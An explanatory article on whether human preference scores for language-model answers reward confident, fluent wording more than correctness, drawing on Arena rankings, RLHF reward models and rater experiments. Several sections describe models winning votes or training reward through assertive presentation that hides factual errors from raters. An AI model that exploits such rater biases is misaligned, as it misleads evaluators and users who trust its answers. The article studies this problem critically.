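# Human Raters' Preference for Assertive, Fluent Answers over Correct Ones

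## What a human preference score is and what it is meant to measure

A human preference score is a person's judgment of the overall quality of an answer from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The person, called a rater, may mark an answer on a scale or choose between two answers. The term also covers rankings computed from these judgments. Developers use preference scores to compare and train models because many requests, such as those for advice or a summary, have no answer key. Researchers have therefore asked how much the scores reflect correctness and usefulness, and how much they reflect presentation, meaning the tone, fluency, layout and wordiness that can change while an answer's factual claims stay the same.

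Suppose someone asks how to keep a loaf of bread from going stale before the weekend. One answer says, "Store the loaf in the refrigerator. The cold halts the process that makes bread stale, so a well-wrapped loaf will stay soft for a full week." Another says, "Keep it wrapped on the counter for a day or two and freeze what you won't eat by then. The fridge slows mould, but bread goes stale faster in there." The second answer is right. Bread goes stale as its starch recrystallises and the crumb hardens, which happens faster in a refrigerator than at room temperature and almost stops in a freezer.

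In two minutes a rater can see that both answers address the question, that neither contains a spelling mistake, and that the first gives a reason and a definite period while the second is a little curt. The rater can also see that the answers contradict each other about the fridge, so at least one must be wrong. A keen baker may know which, but anyone else would have to leave the task, search and weigh up the results, then do the same for the next pair. A rater who saw only the first bread answer would not have the contradiction as a warning. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, argue that raters look for shortcuts and so rely more on surface properties such as fluency than on properties that take work to check. Their own raters agreed much more closely on whether an answer had refused the request (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether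 it contained a factual error (0.64).

### Marks, choices and the people who make them

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a sample scale for rating single answers, on which 5 means "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and 1 means "incorrect or unhelpful". Each score combines several judgements, so someone who later finds a 1 in the data can't tell whether the answer was false or just unhelpful. The first bread answer might get a 4 from a rater who trusts it and a 1 from a rater who knows about starch.

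Developers more often ask raters to choose between two answers. Raters may also be able to mark how strongly they prefer one, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties, but developers commonly keep only which answer won before they train on the data. As Lambert points out, the winning answer need not be correct. Both answers may be wrong, even if one is better than the other.

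Raters and the guidance they receive vary widely between studies. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per question, and for evaluation they also rated overall quality from 1 to 7. Even with this preparation, two contractors agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time. By contrast, Hosking and colleagues collected their quality scores from crowd raters, people who take paid tasks online without training in the subject, and asked them to rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

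Members of the public also rate answers on Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they chose comparisons because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading standard. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count toward the ranking. By 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

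Arena voters have one advantage over contractors, which is that they wrote the question and know what they wanted from it. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their contractors had to guess what the writer of each question wanted. But people often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so voters may be no better than contractors at spotting a false detail.

Whether people rate answers on an absolute scale or choose between two affects how well their scores can be compared over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% over the period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters grew harsher, so a change in who was voting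 cannot fully explain the rise. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the decisive votes. The paper models voters as rejecting both answers when neither meets their threshold, and otherwise picking the one that seems better. Over those months the threshold rose, or voters noticed more flaws, but the models' order stayed the same. The same absolute rating therefore measures different things in 2023 and 2024, while choices between two answers remain more comparable over time. In both cases voters judge quality as it appears to them, and a stable preference is not evidence that they are judging truth.

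### From votes to a ranking

Arena turns its votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength number. If $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the strengths of models A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and only the difference between the strengths matters. The statistician searches for the set of strengths under which the votes that people actually cast are most probable. Leaderboards then stretch the numbers onto a scale like the one for chess players. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of the French government's arena Compar:IA, spell out the usual convention: a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning. For a gap of $D$ points the formula becomes

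$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of decisive votes, and a 100-point lead to 64%. Gaps between neighbouring models are usually far smaller. In a sample ranking that accompanied *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published software, OpenAI's o3 scored 1,079 points and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1,061. That 18-point lead corresponds to a win probability of 52.6%, or between two and three more wins per hundred votes than an even split. A habit of presentation that won a model that many extra votes would be enough to produce the whole gap.

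A model's strength is a single number that rises in the same way whether the model wins votes because its answers are right or because they sound right. Arena can add measured features such as length to the formula, a method known as style control. Zilinskas and colleagues state that arena rankings in general measure human preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability.

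### Training on preferences

Developers also use preference scores to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect human choices between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how people would score that answer. Finally they adjust the language model, over many rounds of trial answers, so that its answers get higher numbers from the reward model. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fitted the reward model with the same formula that Arena uses, but scored single answers instead of whole models. The gap between two answers' rewards gives the odds that a rater would prefer the first. They also penalised the language model for drifting far from its starting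 point, to limit how much it could exploit flaws in the reward model. Their reward models predicted the choices of the raters who had trained them about 72% of the time, close to the rate at which the raters agreed with one another. The reward model gets no separate information about which answers were true, so nothing in its training teaches it to penalise mistakes that raters consistently miss. RLHF is now one stage of training among several. Developers also train models on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the result without using human preferences.

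### Helpful, accurate, honest, persuasive

Developers usually intend a human preference score to measure "helpfulness", by which Ouyang and colleagues mean that the model follows the user's instructions and works out what the user intended. Their main measure of helpfulness was how often raters preferred the model's answers. This is a reasonable choice when nothing better exists, but it cannot reveal when raters prefer an answer that does not help.

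Factual accuracy is how well an answer's claims match the world. An answer can be accurate without being helpful, and vice versa. Suppose someone asks how to keep a loaf of bread from going stale. "Bread goes stale largely because its starch recrystallises" is accurate but doesn't tell them what to do. "Freeze it, because the cold kills the bacteria that make bread stale" gives a false reason, but freezing the loaf will still keep it from going stale.

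An honest speaker does not try to make others believe what the speaker thinks is false. Someone who learned the refrigerator rule from a grandparent and passes it on in good faith is wrong but not dishonest. A lie can also happen to be true, though this is rarer. Suppose a spiteful neighbour wrongly thinks the fridge keeps bread soft and tells you to keep yours out of it, hoping to ruin the bread. The neighbour is lying, even though the advice is correct. Judging honesty therefore requires knowing what the speaker believes. Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to find out what a language model "believes", so they instead measured truthfulness, which is whether its statements are true. A rater who sees only the text of an answer has the same problem, and can at best identify a false statement without learning whether it was a lie.

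Persuasiveness is how far an answer moves the reader toward what it says. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) measured it by asking people for an estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate, and letting them revise. They divided the distance a person moved by the distance between the first estimate and the advice, which gives 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if the person adopts it fully. This fraction doesn't depend on whether the advice was good. The first bread answer may well be more persuasive than the second, although it is false and will leave the asker with a stale loaf. The second is accurate and useful even if it doesn't persuade the reader to keep the bread out of the fridge.

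What a preference score measures depends partly on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Scores from the same contractors for the same kind of answer therefore measured different things at the two stages.

Assertiveness and fluency are easy to confuse because good human experts' answers often have both. Assertiveness is how strongly the wording commits to a claim. In "The fridge definitely makes bread stale faster," the word "definitely" is a booster, which strengthens the claim. Using "may" instead would weaken it, and such a word is called a hedge. Fluency is how easily and naturally the text reads. "As regards staling, refrigeration has the effect of its acceleration" is assertive but hard to read.

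Calibration is the match between a speaker's expressed confidence and how often the speaker is right. Among claims that a well-calibrated speaker makes with 70% confidence, about 70% are true. Assertiveness and fluency can be noticed in a single sentence, but assessing calibration requires checking many claims against the facts. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A person who half remembers something about bread and fridges, guesses, and writes "definitely keep it out of the fridge" has made a true claim with more certainty than their evidence warranted. The claim is accurate, but a speaker who habitually guesses with such certainty is miscalibrated. Whether the speaker is also dishonest depends on whether they feigned the certainty or sincerely felt it.

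### Why confidence and easy reading pass for truth

Psychologists studied how confidence affects people's judgments of advisers long before chatbots were rated. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Across three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought they were. In the third experiment, it also affected how many correct calls the students thought each adviser had made. Price and Stone explained the preference by a rule of thumb they called the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

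Trusting the more confident speaker can be reasonable. Thomas and McFadyen developed a mathematical theory of this rule, the confidence heuristic, which Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*. In the theory, people speak about as confidently as their knowledge warrants, so if two people want the same outcome and one knows more, deferring to the more confident one is an efficient way to pool what they know. Pulford and colleagues gave one member of each pair strong evidence about a target and the other weak evidence, and the better-informed partner tended to persuade the other. They had expected a weaker effect over instant messaging, without faces and voices, but it was about the same, so wording alone can convey confidence. Most people recognise that the rule is less reliable when interests differ, as when a used-car dealer sounds confident to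 a customer. With a chatbot, the doubtful condition is that confidence matches knowledge, because there is no guarantee that a model words its answers more firmly when its evidence is stronger.

Confidence persuades people much less once they can see who was right. Sah and colleagues had students guess people's weights from photographs with help from an adviser who was either very confident or hesitant, and either always right or always wrong. Students who learned the truth after each guess rated the confident, wrong advisers least credible. Students who never learned the truth moved 93% of the way to a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way to a hesitant one's, whether or not the adviser was right. A third group could pay a small price to learn the truth, and 53% of those with a hesitant adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. A rater without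 an answer key resembles the second group, and a rater who could look up the answer but would lose time doing so resembles the third. The comparison is imperfect because these advisers stated their confidence as a percentage, while someone rating a chatbot must infer it from prose. A rater's own ignorance probably adds to the effect. In the two experiments of *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, where participants also had no information about accuracy, other people's confidence swayed them most when they were unsure of their own estimates.

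Ease of reading can also make a statement seem truer. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for the feeling of ease with which a person takes something in. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", some in colours that stood out from the white background and some in paler ones. The students more often judged a statement true when its colour made it easy to read. The effect was small, but colour has no bearing on geography. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews similar results for other sources of ease. People believe statements more after repetition, and they find a rhyming proverb truer than the same proverb without the rhyme.

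Reber and Unkelbach argue that people are justified in treating ease of processing as a sign of truth if most of the statements they meet are true. Meeting a statement before makes it easier to process, so under that condition the statements that feel easy will mostly be true as well. People seem to learn this link from experience, and experience can reverse it. Unkelbach trained participants on statements in which the easy-to-read ones were always false, and afterwards they judged hard-to-read statements true more often. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found the link harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour. In the texts readers have met all their lives, smooth, orderly prose usually took some effort to write and often went with some knowledge of the subject. A language model can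 produce such prose just as easily on any subject, whether its sentences are true or false.

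## How an assertive tone hides factual errors from raters

If readers treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, raters should miss more mistakes in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Hosking and colleagues tested this in 2023 and published the results the following year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their first experiment tested which errors lower an answer's overall score, and their second tested whether tone changes which errors raters report. Their raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals. The models were from 2023 and made many more mistakes than current ones, so we can infer little about today's chatbots from the error rates, though the way people read has probably changed less.

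### Which errors cost an answer points

The first experiment asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions based on a specification, and explanations of how to do everyday tasks. The 900 answers came from four models and a set of human-written reference texts. Crowd raters saw two answers at a time. One group marked each answer yes or no for ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, repetition, irrelevance, factual error and "inconsistency", meaning the answer misrepresented something in the request. A separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Each answer got four ratings from each group. The researchers averaged the quality scores and took the majority verdict on each error, counting a tie as half.

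They then predicted the second group's scores from the first group's error marks. Let $x_{ik}$ be 1 if raters marked answer $i$ for error $k$, and 0 if they did not. The predicted score is

$$\hat{y}_i = b - \sum_k w_k x_{ik}$$

where $b$ is the expected score of an answer with no marked errors and $w_k$ is the number of points that error $k$ costs. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that bring the predictions closest to the actual scores $y_i$. The Lasso, the version used here, also charges for the size of the weights. In its usual form it minimises

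$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \alpha \sum_k |w_k|$$

and Hosking and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01. An error that barely improves the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero, which leaves a shorter list of errors that seem to matter.

The Lasso regression gave nonzero weights to six of the ten error types. Refusal lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less. The weights changed little when the researchers left out each error type in turn. The four error types with no weight were also the rarest, and the Lasso tends to drop rare errors because they affect few predictions. Raters saw hardly any harmful answers, so the result does not show that they forgive them. This also makes the weight on refusal more striking, because raters marked refusals in only about 2% of answers and factual errors in about 6%.

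The low weight on factual errors is harder to interpret. The quality raters may have noticed the errors and not minded, or they may have missed them. The error labels also came from crowdworkers, in a separate group. If that group overlooked many false claims, the answers treated as error-free in the regression often contained errors too, which would lower the estimated weight even if the quality raters cared a great deal about truth.

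People who had completed the error checklist then gave an overall score. For almost every type of error, their scores correlated more strongly with the error marks than the separate group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that looking for specific errors makes people weigh them more heavily. Some of the difference may instead arise because the same people gave both the scores and the error marks. A rater who imagined a mistake would both mark it and lower the score, which strengthens the correlation without any priming.

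The researchers also included distractors, which were a model's answers to other requests. Raters scored a distractor below the answer next to it more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention, and they rightly marked distractors as irrelevant. But they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than ordinary answers. A correct explanation of how to descale a kettle is still correct under a question about bread, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression affected the other judgements. Some of these mistakes were more understandable. "Holds 1.7 litres of water" looks false under a request to describe a toaster, even if it is true of the kettle it was written for.

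### The same requests in different tones

In the second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions to the requests. They told the model to be cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic"; to be authoritative and persuasive, as if very knowledgeable; to use simple words, as if speaking to a child; or to use complex, technical language. With a baseline that had no added instruction, there were five conditions and 1,500 answers. The answers came from the four earlier models and Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Separate groups of crowd raters scored quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The last group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended, though simpler answers also seemed less assertive.

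An instruction to sound sure might change how many mistakes a model makes as well as how it words them. To estimate the true error rates, Hosking and colleagues carefully labelled 300 of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Crowd raters | Authors | Crowd rate ÷ authors' rate | Gap in percentage points |
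|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 | 16.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 | 5.4 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 | 22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.20 | 19.9 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 0.24 | 14.3 |

Crowd raters reported the most factual errors in answers written under the cautious instruction, where the authors found the fewest. From the cautious instruction to the assertive one, the error rate the authors found roughly doubled, while the rate crowd raters reported fell by more than two thirds.

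The ratios compare how many answers were marked wrong, not which ones, so they don't give the share of errors that raters found. At the rates in the table, the authors would call 125 of 1,000 cautious answers wrong, and crowd raters would mark 71. Raters would have found 57% of the errors if all 71 marks were correct, but only 9% if 11 marked real errors and the other 60 were false alarms among the 875 correct answers. An uncertain tone might therefore make people more suspicious of every answer without helping them find the errors.

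The ratio sets a ceiling on the share of errors that the majority of raters reported. Out of 1,000 assertive answers, the authors would call 246 wrong and the crowd would mark 22. Even if all 22 marks were deserved, the majority would have reported no more than 9% of the errors. Individual raters may have done better, because an error that one rater in four spots and three miss doesn't appear in the crowd's rate. If each rater independently had a 25% chance of catching any given error, the combined verdicts would include only about 16% of the errors.

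The raters' instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts. But they earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time the rater had to read the request, sometimes a whole news article, and both answers, then go through the checklist for each answer. Experts given more time might do better, and other studies have tested this.

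Raters also missed errors that they could have found on the page, so missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. To spot inconsistency, a rater only has to compare the answer with the request. Crowd raters marked inconsistency in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the authors found it in 14.6% and 19.3%. Crowd raters also marked only 1.2% of assertive answers as repetitive, while the authors marked 10.5%. Assertive answers may have made a good impression that discouraged close reading, the reverse of what seems to have happened with the distractors.

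### How much the numbers can support

The authors labelled 300 answers across five conditions, so each of their percentages rests on 60 answers or fewer. The published figures fit 12 wrong answers out of 59 at baseline, 6 out of 48 under the cautious instruction and 14 out of 57 under the assertive one. The standard error measures how far a rate from a sample of $n$ answers typically strays by chance:

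$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At baseline this gives $\sqrt{0.203 \times 0.797 / 59} = 0.052$, or 5.2 percentage points. The figures for the cautious and assertive instructions are 4.8 and 5.7. The crowd's rates are more precise, with standard errors below two points, because they cover more answers. (Some of the crowd's rates for other errors are as low as 0.2%, which fewer than 60 answers cannot produce, so the two columns describe different though overlapping sets.) Treating the two sources of error as independent gives these rough results:

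- Averaged over the baseline, cautious and assertive conditions, the crowd's rate was 14.6 points below the authors', with a standard error of 3.1. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap of nearly five standard errors.
- The gap was 16.9 points wider under the assertive instruction than under the cautious one, with a standard error of 7.7. If tone made no difference, chance would produce a contrast at least this large about 3% of the time.
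- The gap was only 6.2 points wider under the assertive instruction than at baseline, with a standard error of 7.9. That difference amounts to three or four of the 57 assertive answers.

Raters therefore clearly missed errors, and there is moderate evidence that they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. There is little evidence that telling a model to be assertive hid more errors than its ordinary manner did. The simple-language condition adds to this doubt, because its gap of 19.9 points was close to the assertive one even though raters found simple answers less assertive. *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* (Hosking, 2024) reports no effect of complexity like the one for assertiveness, but its samples were so small that it could easily have missed one.

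These calculations assume that only the tone changed, but the content changed too. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B model gave a baseline recipe with 500 grams of sloes to a litre of gin, plus cinnamon, cloves and nutmeg. Under the assertive instruction, it gave a different recipe, with half a cup of sloes boiled in sugar and water. Under the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. The three answers make different claims, with different chances of being wrong and of being caught. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. A rater with three minutes can check more of a short answer, so length alone might explain part of the narrower gap.

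Refusals complicate the comparison further. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers dropped refusals because raters find them hard to judge for other errors. The remaining cautious answers may have been to easier requests. The researchers reached much the same conclusions when they included refusals, but that doesn't make the remaining requests comparable.

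The reference labels could be biased because Hosking and his co-authors, who assigned them, knew the hypothesis and could tell which answers sounded assertive. Hosking writes that they had a "vested interest in the study" and so checked each output carefully. That is a fair reason to trust their diligence, but labels from someone with no stake in the result would be more convincing. The paper reports agreement among the crowd raters but not among the authors. If the authors had passed just two more assertive answers as correct and faulted two more cautious ones, the contrast between the two conditions would have fallen from 16.9 points to 9.3, little more than one standard error.

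### Assertiveness, quality and a comparison with Llama 2

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. For complexity and quality, it was 0.53. Different people supplied the two sets of ratings, so the correlation can't come from individual raters giving high marks on everything to answers they liked. But it doesn't show that assertive wording raises the quality score. The form measured assertiveness by asking "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and an answer can be persuasive because it is complete and well reasoned. A refusal would probably score low on both measures. Length may matter too, since raters preferred longer answers until they became repetitive, and longer answers may also seem more authoritative. Hosking and colleagues say that the causal direction is hard to determine.

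The instructions offer slightly better evidence, because the researchers controlled them. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored a little higher for quality than the baseline, and cautious ones scored lowest. But the answers also differed in content, so the scores may reflect what the models left out when told to act unfamiliar with the topic.

If assertiveness does raise scores, training on those scores could make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. At a given level of quality, Llama 2's answers seemed more assertive. Its style also changed more under the hidden instructions, and its quality scores fell further. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, but even that may overstate its strength,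 because the two models differed in size, maker and training data, and both had learned from human preferences in some form. Blunsom and Bartolo also worked for Cohere, whose model appeared "humble" in the comparison. A proper test would train the same starting model both ways, and later work on the effects of training comes closer to that.

### Changing only the words

A cleaner experiment would keep the claims and length fixed and change only the words that express certainty. For example, "The fridge will definitely keep bread soft" and "The fridge may perhaps keep bread soft" contain the same mistake. The researchers would plant the errors themselves, so they would know in advance which answers were wrong, and would assign the tone at random. They would also include correct answers in every tone, to tell whether raters were finding errors or were just suspicious of answers in general.

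In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 online participants one item each: an image and a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They then randomly assigned each text a hedged, neutral or confident tone, which they set by swapping words such as "might" and "definitely". The versions differed in length by an average of 1.5 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

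Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. The drop from hedged to confident is a little over two standard errors, about as strong statistically as the cautious-to-assertive contrast in Hosking and colleagues' data, but without the changes in content and length. The effect is much smaller, which suggests that those changes accounted for a good part of the effect in the earlier study. Tone had no detectable effect on how far participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system, so raters can become less likely to report a mistake without feeling more trusting.

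The drop may partly reflect fewer false alarms, because the three percentages seem to include the texts with sound reasoning. They average 46%, close to the average for all four kinds of text (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). Participants reported errors in 15.5% of the sound texts, and a confident tone may have reduced those reports too. It probably also made real flaws harder to notice, since the effect of tone was largest for texts with a missing step. The verdict also affected how participants judged the reasoning. They found fault with 4% of the sound texts when the verdict matched the benchmark's label and with 27% when it didn't, which resembles the distractor result. Moral reasoning about pictures also differs from factual answers, and a missing step is a different kind of flaw from a false date.

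*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) used factual questions and many more people. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one chatbot answer, either correct or clearly wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They rated correct answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. Showing high rather than low confidence therefore raised perceived accuracy as much as being correct did, and it did so for both correct and wrong answers. Both effects were small, and most of the signs were labels or percentages attached to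 the answer. The one version that conveyed confidence through the answer's wording also added claims about sources, such as that plant experts agreed, so this experiment is weaker evidence about tone than the one by Park and colleagues.

A more confident answer is not always more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) separately varied the confidence and the amount of detail in AI answers and measured how far 304 people changed their beliefs. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone moved beliefs most. Very confident answers also shifted people's beliefs but led fewer of them to switch sides. The study measured belief change, not whether people overlooked errors, but it gives reason not to assume that each increase in confidence has the same effect.

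Hedges can help people find errors if they are attached to the claims that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added hedges only to an AI partner's contributions that they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones barely changed, from 79% to 74%. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the system's own uncertainty, only 69% of the hedges fell on real errors, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant. Acceptance of the errors that these hedges missed went from 56% to 62%, a difference that could be due to chance.

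## Whether expertise, time and tools help raters find errors

A rater may approve the advice to keep bread in the fridge because they don't know how bread goes stale. Others may suspect a mistake but have only two minutes, or have enough time but no reliable source. Some may have everything they need but not bother to check, because the job pays the same whatever the verdict. Each problem has its own remedy: hiring people who know the subject, paying for more time, supplying evidence, or rewarding accurate verdicts. Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters worked quickly, for a flat fee, on subjects they had no training in, so their missed errors could have had several causes.

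### Raters who know the subject

Experts pay more attention to facts than crowd raters do, at least when they explain their choices. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields, including biology, law and history. These experts compared 140 pairs of answers, some written by people and some by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and wrote a paragraph justifying each choice. Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of these justifications with 50 that crowd raters had written for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions with the help of web pages. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their justifications, while crowd raters mentioned it in 20. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowd raters. Crowd raters more often chose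 based on brevity or specific detail, which anyone can judge just by reading the answers.

One expert marked down an answer about blood clots because it suggested that blood thinners break clots up. A crowd rater could have looked that up, but only after suspecting it was wrong. An expert doesn't need to look up such a claim and, perhaps more usefully, can tell which other claims need checking.

These counts show what raters said they weighed, and a rater can weigh facts heavily and still miss errors. The two groups also judged different questions. Experts had to justify every choice, while crowd raters could choose whether to. The experts wrote about three times as much, so they had more room to mention facts. Experts in the same field also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement ranged from 0.40 (economics) to 0.65 (history). Ease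 of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups. One expert preferred an answer about baldness because it gave an environmental cause, sun exposure, as well as a hormonal one, but sunlight is not an established cause of that pattern of hair loss.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, directly measured how often programmers missed errors in ChatGPT's answers. Their 12 participants, eleven students and one software engineer, had three to eight years of programming experience. Each had 20 minutes to work through questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and saw an answer from the free version of ChatGPT available at the time beside one from a person. They could search the web and run the code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight available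 questions wrongly, and the participants failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers.

The raters noticed differences in quality, scoring the human answers 4.41 for correctness on a scale from 1 to 5 and ChatGPT's 3.21. They preferred the human answer about 65% of the time. But when they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77% of cases. If correctness had guided those choices, correct answers should have been over-represented among them, and there is no sign that they were. Seven of the 12 raters said afterwards that a wrong answer had convinced them because its explanation was logical, thorough and easy to read.

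Six of the 12 programmers blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing an error. This is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter, because the programmers judged only 56 pairs between them and could skip questions on topics they did not know, which removed the cases where ignorance would have done most harm. The study also had no comparison group of non-programmers. Kabir and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contained any factual, conceptual, coding or terminology error, so some of the misses may have been small slips. Together with Xu and colleagues' results, the study makes it likely that experts catch some errors others would miss, but neither study shows how many fewer they miss. The programmers' 39% miss rate shows that people with a background in the subject, a search engine and a way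 to test the answer can still miss many errors.

### Evidence, explanations and verdicts from AI

A good source might make up for a rater's lack of knowledge. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people recruited online to judge whether claims were true. The claims, half of them false, came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool one another. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, explanations arguing both sides, or passages and an explanation together. ChatGPT's verdicts, based on the same passages, were right for 78% of the claims.

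With the claim alone, people were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%, and the explanations took a minute per claim where the passages took two and a half. The averages make the explanation look like a bargain. Dividing the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right gives a different picture:

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
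|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Where ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. Each group had only 16 people, so the figures are rough. The fall from 49% to 35% is a little under two standard errors, and the gap between people shown passages and people shown the explanation is a little over two. People who followed a wrong explanation often said that it looked convincing, particularly when it quoted a passage, or that they knew nothing about the topic. Those who rejected one had often noticed a contradiction in it. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American politician Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts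 and a cemetery in New York. A careful reader could notice this without knowing anything about Hughes.

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a larger test on answers from a working chatbot. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's model, and asked 475 crowd raters to research whether each was accurate. Individual raters matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several raters matched it 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker that searched the web reached 87.7%. (These accuracy figures count false alarms as well as missed errors, so they are not detection rates.)

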